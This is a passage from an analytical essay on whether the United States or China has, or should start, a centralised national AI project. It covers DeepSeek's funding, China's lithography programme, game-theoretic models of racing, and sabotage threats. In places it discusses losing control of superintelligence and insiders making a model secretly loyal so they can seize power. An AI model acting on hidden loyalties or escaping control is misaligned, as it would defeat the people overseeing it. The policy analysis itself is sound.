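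This money has not made DeepSeek a state lab. *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) reports that its founder, Liang Wenfeng, led an earlier investment himself and kept control of the company. He had been telling investors that he still meant to pursue AGI, so he had that aim before the state could have set it. The other investors are a mixed group, including a fund backed by a luggage maker. The luggage maker disclosed that the fund paid 2.9 billion yuan for an indirect stake of 0.83%, according to *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b* (AsiaOne, 2026). That values DeepSeek at about 351 billion yuan, which is 67 billion Singapore dollars or roughly 52 billion US dollars. There is much less public evidence about state money in Moonshot.

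Officials have more influence over DeepSeek than their shares would give them. Singer and Sheehan cite reports that the provincial government of Zhejiang screens investors before they can meet the company's leaders, and has told headhunters to leave its staff alone. Together with the limits on foreign travel, these measures protect DeepSeek from losing people and secrets. None of them controls what Liang trains. They look more like a government's attempt to keep a valuable asset it has found than a response to an American lead.

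### The machines China cannot buy

China's closest equivalent to the Manhattan Project is an effort to build chipmaking machines, not AI models. Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025), based on accounts from people who know the project, reports that engineers in a guarded Shenzhen laboratory have built a prototype of an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine, the kind that ASML may not sell to China. The government runs the project, and Huawei coordinates companies and state institutes with thousands of engineers between them. Some of the staff are former ASML employees working under false names. About a hundred recent graduates take apart old machines and rebuild the parts, with a camera filming each desk.

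The prototype produced extreme ultraviolet light in early 2025 but had made no working chips by December. The government wants chips from it by 2028, and people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic. Either date would be fast compared with ASML, which had a working prototype in 2001 but didn't see the technology used to make commercial chips until 2019, although ASML had nobody to copy. The hardest part for China is the optics, which ASML gets from the German company Zeiss.

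China's lithography programme is the clearest reactive programme on either side. ASML has machines that China lacks and, because of export controls, cannot buy. Chinese leaders are reminded of this every year. The dates also fit. The United States began pressing the Dutch government to block EUV sales in 2018, and China began its drive to recruit chip experts from abroad in 2019. China already wanted its own chip industry, so it might have worked on lithography anyway. But if it could have bought the machines, it would have had much less reason to copy them in secret at this speed.

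China has also started to make its own version of ASML's older immersion machines. Aishengna, a state-owned company in Shanghai, manufactures them. Two other state-owned firms set it up in August 2023 with 7 billion yuan of registered capital. Potkin reports in *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says* that it has absorbed teams from two leading Chinese lithography companies. The plan was to build about five machines in 2026 and about 20 in 2027. The machines still need testing and are far from matching ASML's, and analysts at JP Morgan warned that a few machines are not the same as reliable mass production.

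Aishengna is the closest either country has come to the most centralized form of national project. It brings together staff from several organisations under one state-owned company. So Beijing is able and willing to merge rival teams when it thinks a technology is important enough. It has done this for chipmaking machines but not for frontier models. One explanation is that it sees the machines as the tighter constraint. Another is that the engineering goal is clearer, because China can compare its machine with one that already works, whereas nobody has yet built AGI.

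### What Beijing wants from AI

Johnson, a fellow at the Jamestown Foundation in Washington, thinks AGI has become one of Beijing's top priorities. On his account, the 2017 plan already included research towards general intelligence, local governments then tried out policies for it, and by August 2025 AI Plus had put AGI-linked goals into national planning. He rejects the common view that Beijing cares mainly about applications. He argues that wide use of AI brings in the money and political support that frontier research needs, while the research gives China a technology that no foreign government can withhold.

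Johnson's evidence is strongest where officials themselves wrote down AGI as a goal, as they did at BIGAI and in the city of Beijing's 2023 measures. It is weaker for the national leadership. Johnson concedes that Xi Jinping did not use the term when he spoke to the Politburo about AI in 2018, and calls Xi's remarks in April 2025 a "tacit" endorsement. For AI Plus, he relies on passages about agents and large models, which any government might want for ordinary economic reasons. The Chinese phrase for AGI can also equally mean general-purpose AI, such as the models behind chatbots. When Anhui province held a competition for applications of "general artificial intelligence" in 2023, with more than 300 teams, it probably meant general-purpose AI rather than AI that matches the human mind.

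Singer and Sheehan, at the Carnegie Endowment, argue instead that Beijing's policy changes with how strong its leaders think China is in AI and with the state of the economy. The leaders loosen the rules and push for growth when they feel behind, and tighten control when they feel strong. After a permissive period from 2017, the party felt confident enough by 2020 to punish China's largest technology companies. The release of ChatGPT ended that confidence in late 2022, when the economy was also in trouble.

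The best example in Singer and Sheehan's account is China's 2023 regulation on generative AI. The April draft would have required developers to guarantee that all their training data and output were true and accurate, which no lab could do. Chinese scholars and companies objected, and regulators issued a much milder version in July. Economic growth had been only 3.1% in 2022, and youth unemployment reached 21.3% in June 2023. Regulators therefore had two reasons to give way, and we can't tell from this episode which mattered more. The same is true of every period Singer and Sheehan describe before 2025, because confidence and growth rose and fell together until then.

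Singer and Sheehan expected 2025 to be a better test of their theory, since DeepSeek's success had restored confidence while the economy stayed weak. Events since then do not clearly favour either half of it. Officials have tightened control over researchers, extending travel approvals to some executives' families, but they have also put more money into the labs and set firmer targets for using AI. Beijing seems to have found that it can control people and promote the industry at the same time. In July 2025, Singer and Sheehan described AI Plus as a "policy meme", a slogan that helped officials gather resources but assigned nobody any tasks. That description is now out of date, because the State Council published its targets a month later.

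The two accounts are partly compatible, since a government could want AGI throughout and still change its methods whenever its position changed. They disagree about what Beijing would do after a setback. If American labs pulled a year ahead, Singer and Sheehan would expect China to relax its rules and give companies more freedom, while Johnson's account suggests the state would direct the same effort more closely. This is the more important disagreement for anyone worried about a Chinese national project, because only Johnson's account leads to one.

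American Affairs takes a third position, which fits the evidence best, that Beijing is supporting several routes and has not settled on one. The heads of Moonshot and Z.ai say they are trying to reach AGI by building ever larger language models. Other Chinese researchers think intelligence will come from robots and vehicles that learn by acting in the world, an idea that now appears in the five-year plan. A third group, perhaps the most influential, treats AI as something like electricity, where most of the benefit goes to whoever finds good uses for it. American Affairs also reports new signs that party officials are taking superintelligence seriously, so the balance between these groups may shift.

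Beijing's handling of American chips is further evidence against a sprint. It has left hundreds of thousands of H200s waiting in Hong Kong while its own labs were short of compute. A government that expected AGI within two or three years, and thought the winner would dominate, would be unlikely to do that. It makes sense if Beijing expects a long contest and fears depending on American suppliers more than losing a year. Johnson could accept this, since he sees self-reliance as part of the goal, but it counts against any claim in Washington that China is already running a crash programme to reach AGI first.

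### Whether either country has a national AI project

The United States does not have a national AI project. Genesis comes close to the loosest form of one because it has a single director and a common platform, but it coordinates government science. The frontier labs contribute computing time and models to it and otherwise operate as before. The commission's programme would come closer, because it would pay the labs to build AGI, but whether it counted would depend on how far the contracts let officials set the direction of the work.

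China is harder to classify. The state decides which foreign chips may enter, screens some of the labs' investors, restricts their researchers' travel and subsidises much of their computing. No American agency has comparable power over OpenAI. But different ministries, provinces and cities hold these powers, and they don't use them toward a single goal. Hangzhou and Shanghai bid against each other for the same companies. DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba compete for chips, staff and users, and their own managers choose which models to train. China has a national strategy for AI and a national project for chipmaking machines, but not yet a national project for frontier AI.

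Either government could move much closer to a national project without announcing anything. China could do so by admitting the H200s and sending them all to one lab. The United States might do so by giving a single company's data centre a DX rating, which would put every other lab behind it in the queue.

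## Whether a state should start before its rival does

Neither the United States nor China has merged its AI labs, so either could still go first. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in June 2024 that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would have a project to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all mental work. He argued in the *IV. The Project* section of Situational Awareness that "earlier seems better" because the government would step in eventually. A project started for this reason would be preemptive, since he thinks America has a lead it could lose.

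### The case for going first

Aschenbrenner worries most that the government will wait until AI is already improving itself, and then have to set up a merged lab, vet the staff and brief officials during a crisis. He cites the slow start of the American atomic bomb project. The physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for his first funding, which was only $6,000, and Leó Szilárd thought slow officials had delayed the project by at least a year. The delay did not matter in the race with Germany, but officials in Washington could not have known that at the time.

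The argument assumes that a project is coming anyway. Hadshar and Davidson, in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), agree that if a project is inevitable, it would be better to shape it early, but they doubt that one is. Rising costs will reduce the number of labs, but more than one can survive if AI earns over twice what it costs to develop. A lab that automated its own research might pull far ahead, but the government could make it sell to its competitors models trained with a tenth of its best model's effective compute. Officials could also work closely with several labs through ordinary defence contracts.

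Spying is a more urgent reason to start early. Harris and Harris (2025) drew on interviews with more than 100 specialists for *America's Superintelligence Project*, a Gladstone AI report, and concluded that China had almost certainly penetrated every American frontier lab. They think America has no lead until it secures the labs, because China can copy whatever the labs invent. Aschenbrenner had already complained, in the "Lock Down the Labs" section of *Situational Awareness*, that AI companies compared their security with other start-ups' instead of with defence projects'.

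Much of the evidence in the Gladstone report comes from anonymous insiders, and some of it is redacted. But the report also cites public cases, including a former Google engineer who stole AI trade secrets and Chinese hackers who targeted OpenAI's employees. The claim that America has no lead goes too far, because Chinese models still trail American ones by several months and spies can't copy chips. Theft may well have shortened that lag.

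Building a secure site also takes years. Harris and Harris say that a finished data centre can't be made secure against Chinese spies, partly because many of its components come from China. In April 2025, researchers at the labs told them that AI able to automate most software engineering was less than a year away, so Harris and Harris wanted work on a secure gigawatt site to begin within months. The researchers were roughly right, since AI now writes most of the leading labs' code. Meanwhile, the companies have built several gigawatts of data centres without a national project. If Harris and Harris are right about retrofitting, a project that took over those data centres would inherit their security weaknesses.

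Supporters also want a long lead because it would give America time to make its models safe. A country that is a year ahead can delay its next model for a few months of safety checks and stay ahead, which a country with a one-month lead can't do. Forethought accepts this logic, but warns that pausing would be politically harder for a project founded to beat China. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) adds that the government would have to want to use its lead this way, and the Trump administration has shown little interest in whether superintelligence would be safe.

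### Objections and replies

China might well respond to an American project by speeding up its own work and trying harder to steal America's. Forethought points out that the American lead could even shrink if Beijing merged its labs faster than Washington did. Harris and Harris concede that a project would invite China to accelerate, but reply that China is already pushing about as hard as it can. Beijing is limiting H200 imports, however, so it probably has room to speed up. Rendall and colleagues find no clear public sign that China is racing to superintelligence, and fear that American talk of a race could start one.

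*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) poses a dilemma about secrecy. If Chinese spies can get into the American project, China keeps pace by copying it. If they can't, China may conclude that it is about to lose permanently and attack. The paper adopts the assumption of the project's supporters that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. Without that assumption, China would have little reason to attack, but America would also have much less need for an emergency merger. A supporter could answer that security is a matter of degree, and that delaying a copy by six months might protect the American lead without making China desperate. That is possible, but only if China judges the lead fairly accurately.

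Forethought is very unsure, but thinks a single project would probably do more harm than good, mainly because of the risk of concentrated power. Competing labs have the expertise to expose one another's misconduct, and they have to offer customers their best models. A single project could keep its best model to itself, and a small group inside it could more easily make the model secretly loyal to them and use it to seize power. The designers could add checks, such as letting many companies sell access to the models, but a project that had become very powerful might ignore those checks.

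*Situational Awareness* turns this objection around. If superintelligence is a weapon, leaving it with companies means trusting their chief executives not to use it against the government. Aschenbrenner argues that we keep nuclear weapons safe by putting them under elected leaders, courts and a military that can refuse illegal orders, not by giving several firms an arsenal each. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that the nuclear model is so safe. An American president can order a nuclear launch without anyone else's consent, and polls find that most Americans are uncomfortable with this. Moving control of AI from a chief executive to the White House could replace one unchecked decision-maker with another.

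Although Harris and Harris want to prepare for a project, they also worry that a political appointee with a four-year term could end up with more power than any leader in history. They want major decisions to require several people's approval. But their requirements for speed and secrecy work against this, because checks slow a project down and secrecy limits how many people can object.

A project might also slow research by adding bureaucracy and reducing the number of teams trying different ideas. Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, add that a secret military programme would make the public distrust AI, just as they think the association with bombs made people distrust nuclear power. They also fear that it would start a race to build huge facilities, at which China excels. China planned 150 new reactors between 2020 and 2035,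 and was adding generating capacity five times as fast as the United States. This last argument is weaker than it looks because China is short of chips, not electricity, and extra power stations won't fix that while the export controls hold.

### A two-state example

Rough estimates of how much each country would gain by pooling its labs' chips show when a country benefits from centralising first. Suppose America's best models are seven months ahead of China's. If only America centralises, pooling the chips of its five largest labs would extend that lead by six months, after allowing for better methods that every lab will soon have anyway.

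The same method gives China a gain of about nine months if it centralises, assuming its largest lab now has a sixth of the country's chips. China gains more than America because its chips are more scattered. The table gives America's lead in months, and a minus sign means China is ahead.

| | China keeps separate labs | China centralises |
|---|---|---|
| America keeps separate labs | 7 | −2 |
| America centralises | 13 | 4 |

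If America centralises and China does not follow, America's lead nearly doubles to 13 months. If China does follow, the lead falls to four months, and America would have been better off if neither country had centralised.

But China might also centralise whatever America does, and then America is better off having done the same, by four months to minus two. What matters is therefore how much an American project would raise the chance of a Chinese one. Call that chance q if America waits and r if it centralises:

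expected lead if America centralises = 13 − 9r

expected lead if America waits = 7 − 9q

Centralising gives the longer expected lead when r − q, the amount by which it raises the chance of a Chinese project, is less than two-thirds. Suppose officials put that chance at 10% if America waits and 50% if it centralises. The expected lead is then 8.5 months from centralising and 6.1 from waiting. If they think centralising would raise the chance from 10% to 90%, its expected lead falls to 4.9 months and they should wait.

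The threshold falls quickly once merging causes delays. If America loses three months to moving staff and rewriting code, centralising is worthwhile only if r − q is below one-third, so the officials who expected a rise from 10% to 50% should now wait. If China also loses three months to its own merger, the threshold is one-half. If America loses six months to its merger, centralising is never worthwhile.

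The example's result also depends on how China's chips are divided. If ByteDance already has a third of them, pooling gains China only about five months. America would then come out slightly ahead even if China followed, as long as America's own merger had no drawbacks.

Going first makes more sense if China will centralise soon whatever America does, or if China won't or can't respond. Waiting makes most sense if China is not racing now but would start if America did. Much of the evidence fits this last case, since Beijing has no national project for frontier models but did react to AlphaGo and to the ban on lithography machines. But if Singer and Sheehan are right about Beijing, it might respond to an American project by giving its labs more freedom instead of merging them.

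An official who cares above all about not falling behind may ignore these odds and centralise, because China gets ahead only if it centralises and America waits. That would make sense if a short Chinese lead were irreversible. Otherwise, America could merge its labs afterwards and regain a lead of about four months.

Governments also care about more than how many months ahead they are. Katzke and Futerman use payoffs that include war, a coup at home and losing control of the AI. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back from building superintelligence and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is a more than one-in-nine chance that its rival will too, so even quite unreliable inspections could give it enough confidence to do so.

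Nearly everything in this comparison depends on the payoff of 2 for winning the race. Katzke and Futerman set it low because they think even the winner would probably suffer a disaster. Someone who thinks an American monopoly on superintelligence would be better than shared restraint would put it above the 10 for shared restraint, and racing would then be the better choice whatever the rival did. The two sides may therefore disagree about whether the race is worth winning even if they agree completely about China.

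### The threat of sabotage

A rival might also try to stop a project instead of matching it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that China would not sit and wait for an American project to succeed. If America kept control of a superintelligence, it could dominate China, and if it lost control, everyone would be in danger. They therefore expect any state that tries for a monopoly on advanced AI to face sabotage. They call this situation mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction that discourages nuclear attacks. The possible attacks form a ladder:

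1. Spies read the lab's messages and learn how its project works.
2. Hackers or bribed insiders secretly damage training data or make chips fail more often, so that the finished model disappoints.
3. Hackers openly attack a data centre's cooling or power supply.
4. Armed forces strike data centres or the power stations that serve them.
5. The conflict spreads to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

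The lower steps are the most plausible. Training runs often go wrong on their own, so a lab might never learn that someone had interfered. But secrecy is a problem for the theory, because sabotage that slows a project down can't deter the other side from starting one unless it knows about the threat. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want governments to make clear in advance what they would attack and how.

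A centralised project would be an unusually good target. Harris and Harris picture a compound in the American desert that satellites could easily see. Burying it would make construction take three to five times as long and could push the total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars, without keeping out hackers or disloyal staff. Dividing the chips among several sites would limit what one strike could destroy, but intelligence specialists told them that the links between the sites would be too exposed.

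Researchers disagree about whether the threat is credible. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear power to stop work that looks harmless, and they note that cyberattacks might not be enough. They think a state would take much larger risks if it could see that its rival's AI was rapidly improving itself. Barnett and Scher list three precedents: American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme, American cyberattacks on North Korea's, and Allied sabotage of Germany's wartime nuclear work. None of these resembles an attack by China on the United States, because Iran and North Korea were far weaker than their attackers and Germany was already at war with the Allies.

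Mutual threats can keep the peace only if each side can see what the other is building and damage it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who favour deterrence over racing in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), worry that if labs became very hard to hack, missiles would be the only threat left. A government might then have to choose between going to war and accepting its rival's lead. Better security for American labs, which nearly everyone in this debate wants, could therefore make a crisis more dangerous.

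Sabotage also changes the two-state example. If China answered an American project with attacks that delayed it by six months, the United States would gain nothing from the project, even if China never merged its own labs. But separate labs are targets too, so only the extra attacks that a merger attracts should count against it.

### Why the state that is behind may go first

In the example, China gains more from centralising than America does. The follower may also be willing to take more risk. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a model of two states that each choose to race towards superintelligence or pause. Racing improves a state's chance of winning, but a state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control of the AI, which is a disaster for both.

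Let C be how bad that disaster is compared with how good a safe win is, and let L be a state's chance of losing when both states make the same choice. If the winner takes everything and there is little uncertainty about the technology, the model's formulas reduce to two rules:

- A state pauses when its rival pauses if C is at least 5.2 × L − 1.
- A state pauses even while its rival races if C is at least 19.7 × L − 1.

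When the leader's chance of losing is 12%, the follower's is 88%. Under the second rule, the leader pauses even against a racing rival once C reaches about 1.4. Under the first rule, the follower keeps racing against a paused leader until C reaches about 3.6. Between those values, the leader pauses and the follower races. The leader will probably win anyway, so hurrying gains it little, whereas most of the follower's chance of winning comes from hurrying. If the two are level, both race whenever C is below about 1.6.

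The model compares racing with pausing, not one project with several labs, but a follower could treat centralising as a way to race. Roussel and colleagues also assume that both governments know how far apart they are and agree on how bad losing control would be. In practice, the governments might disagree about both.

In AI 2027, a fictional scenario, China centralizes its AI development before America does. It sees in 2026 that it is falling behind, mainly because it lacks compute. It then sends all the new AI chips it makes or smuggles to one site, the Centralized Development Zone, which ends up with millions of chips and a tenth of the world's AI compute, about as much as a single top American lab has. America combines its leading labs only in 2027, and only in one of the scenario's two endings.

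The scenario isn't evidence of what China will do. Its date for the Chinese project has almost passed, and no such site is publicly known. Its figures for the end of 2025 were quite accurate, but China's share of the world's AI compute has probably fallen since then, to about 7%. A Chinese project would therefore start from a weaker position than in the scenario, which gives Beijing a stronger motive to pool its chips but makes success less likely.

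If China went first in order to catch up, its project would be reactive, because America is ahead. An American merger announced the following week would still be preemptive, because China would have a project but not yet a lead. Many Americans would call the merger a reaction, but in the sense that matters here it would be one only if officials had waited until they believed the Chinese project had overtaken them.

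### Whether waiting is safe

America could safely wait if it could spot a Chinese project early enough to respond. The physical signs would be hard to hide. Everyone Harris and Harris asked, from intelligence officers to energy specialists, agreed that a superintelligence project's electricity use would reveal it. Katzke and Futerman add that a rival could watch construction, supply chains and researchers' movements. They also warn that detection could become harder if labs learned to train a model across many scattered sites, or needed far fewer chips.

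Seeing a building is easier than knowing its purpose. Each of the main warning signs also has an innocent explanation.

| Sign | What it might mean | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites see a very large new data centre | One project is preparing a huge training run | A cloud company is adding capacity for its customers |
| One lab gets chips that belonged to several companies | The state is pooling compute | One company is renting chips to another |
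| China delivers transformers and generators late | Beijing is keeping the parts for its own sites | Factories can't keep up with American orders |
| AI researchers lose the right to travel freely | They are working on a secret project | Officials fear that foreign companies will hire them |
| Labs stop publishing their methods | The state has classified the work | The labs don't want competitors to copy them |

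Several of these have already happened without a national project. China restricts its researchers' travel, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google stopped publishing important details of their models for their own reasons. In 2026 Anthropic rented an entire data centre from SpaceX, a competitor, and an analyst in Beijing who saw only where the chips were going could have mistaken the deal for the start of an American merger.

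A single sign of a secret project proves little. Suppose the chance that China has started one is 5%, and that a certain sign appears in 80% of cases with a project and 20% of cases without one. Seeing the sign raises the chance to only about 17%. A second, independent sign of the same strength would raise it to about 46%. But the signs are rarely independent, since a government that becomes more worried about spies may restrict travel and publishing at the same time.

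An analyst can also misjudge the size of a real investment. In early 2025 China announced an investment of a trillion yuan in AI infrastructure, which Harris and Harris treat as a possible first step towards a national superintelligence project. They value it at $275 billion after adjusting for lower prices in China. At the exchange rate they quote, it would be about $137 billion. The adjustment is reasonable for wages and buildings, but chips cost China at least as much as they cost anyone else. Either figure is much less than the $740 billion that four American companies may spend in 2026 alone.

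Some people also benefit from alarm about a rival. Rendall and colleagues compare technology companies that now warn about China with earlier groups that had inside information and a stake in a bigger budget, such as the US Air Force during the missile gap. They think some of those warning about China are sincere, while others may be exaggerating on purpose. Such claims are hard to check in AI because tests of a model's ability are much less exact than a count of missiles, and two governments can look at the same results and disagree about who is ahead.

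The best warning sign would be hard to fake and have few ordinary explanations. If Beijing released the H200s in Hong Kong and sent them all to a single lab, that would be stronger evidence than any number of speeches. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest going further and letting each side inspect the other's largest data centres, perhaps using AI inspectors that report only whether a site is breaking the agreed limits. Both governments would have to trust the inspector, so this is a long way off.

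How far a late warning would set a state back depends mostly on how fast AI is improving itself. Pooling chips gives a one-off gain, so a government that merged its labs six months after its rival would later recover most of the lost ground. It might not recover if AI were by then doing a decade's research in a year, because six months would equal about five years of research at the ordinary pace.

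### Between one project and none

Chessen and Martell would model a national programme on Apollo instead of the Manhattan Project. It would be open and civilian, and would pay for AI education, energy, safety research and uses in medicine and government. This would alarm China less than a secret laboratory would, and it could improve security and safety at the labs. But it would add little to America's lead in frontier models, because the labs would keep their chips and their own plans.

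An allied partnership is closer to a single project. Situational Awareness models this on the Quebec Agreement of the Second World War, in which Churchill and Roosevelt agreed to pool their nuclear work and not to use the weapons against each other. Aschenbrenner would include Britain because of Google DeepMind, and Japan and South Korea because of their place in the chip supply chain. Allies would add few chips, since most of the world's AI compute is already in America, and including them would give spies more targets. But they could make the export controls harder to evade, and they would have some say over how America used the results.

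China would probably see an allied project as being as threatening as an American one. Aschenbrenner hopes to make it less threatening by sharing the peaceful benefits of superintelligence with countries that give up their own projects. It is hard to see why China, which has several frontier labs, would accept this offer, though it might appeal to a country with none.

Forethought suggests a single project with limited powers. It would do only the first stage of training and the safety tests, then share models close to the frontier with many companies, which would adapt them and sell access. This would keep most of the gain from pooling, because a large linked cluster helps most in that first stage, while leaving some power outside the project. The plan would still need a rule the project could not quietly drop once it was far ahead.

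The least centralized option is several secured labs. The government would set strict security standards or provide the protection itself, and a central body would have to approve any attempt to train a much more capable model. The labs would remain separate, so America would forgo the months it could gain by pooling their resources, but it would keep the competition that has put different labs in front at different times. China would have less reason to merge its own labs in response. If theft is shrinking America's lead as much as Harris and Harris believe, better security could also do more for that lead than pooling would.

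Critics might answer that companies will never accept military security, or that officials will enforce it badly. Forethought acknowledges that it is not an expert on this, and that its preference for several labs could be wrong if only a single project can be made secure. But the government could start building a secure data centre long before anyone decides whether to merge the labs, because it takes years to build and would be useful either way.
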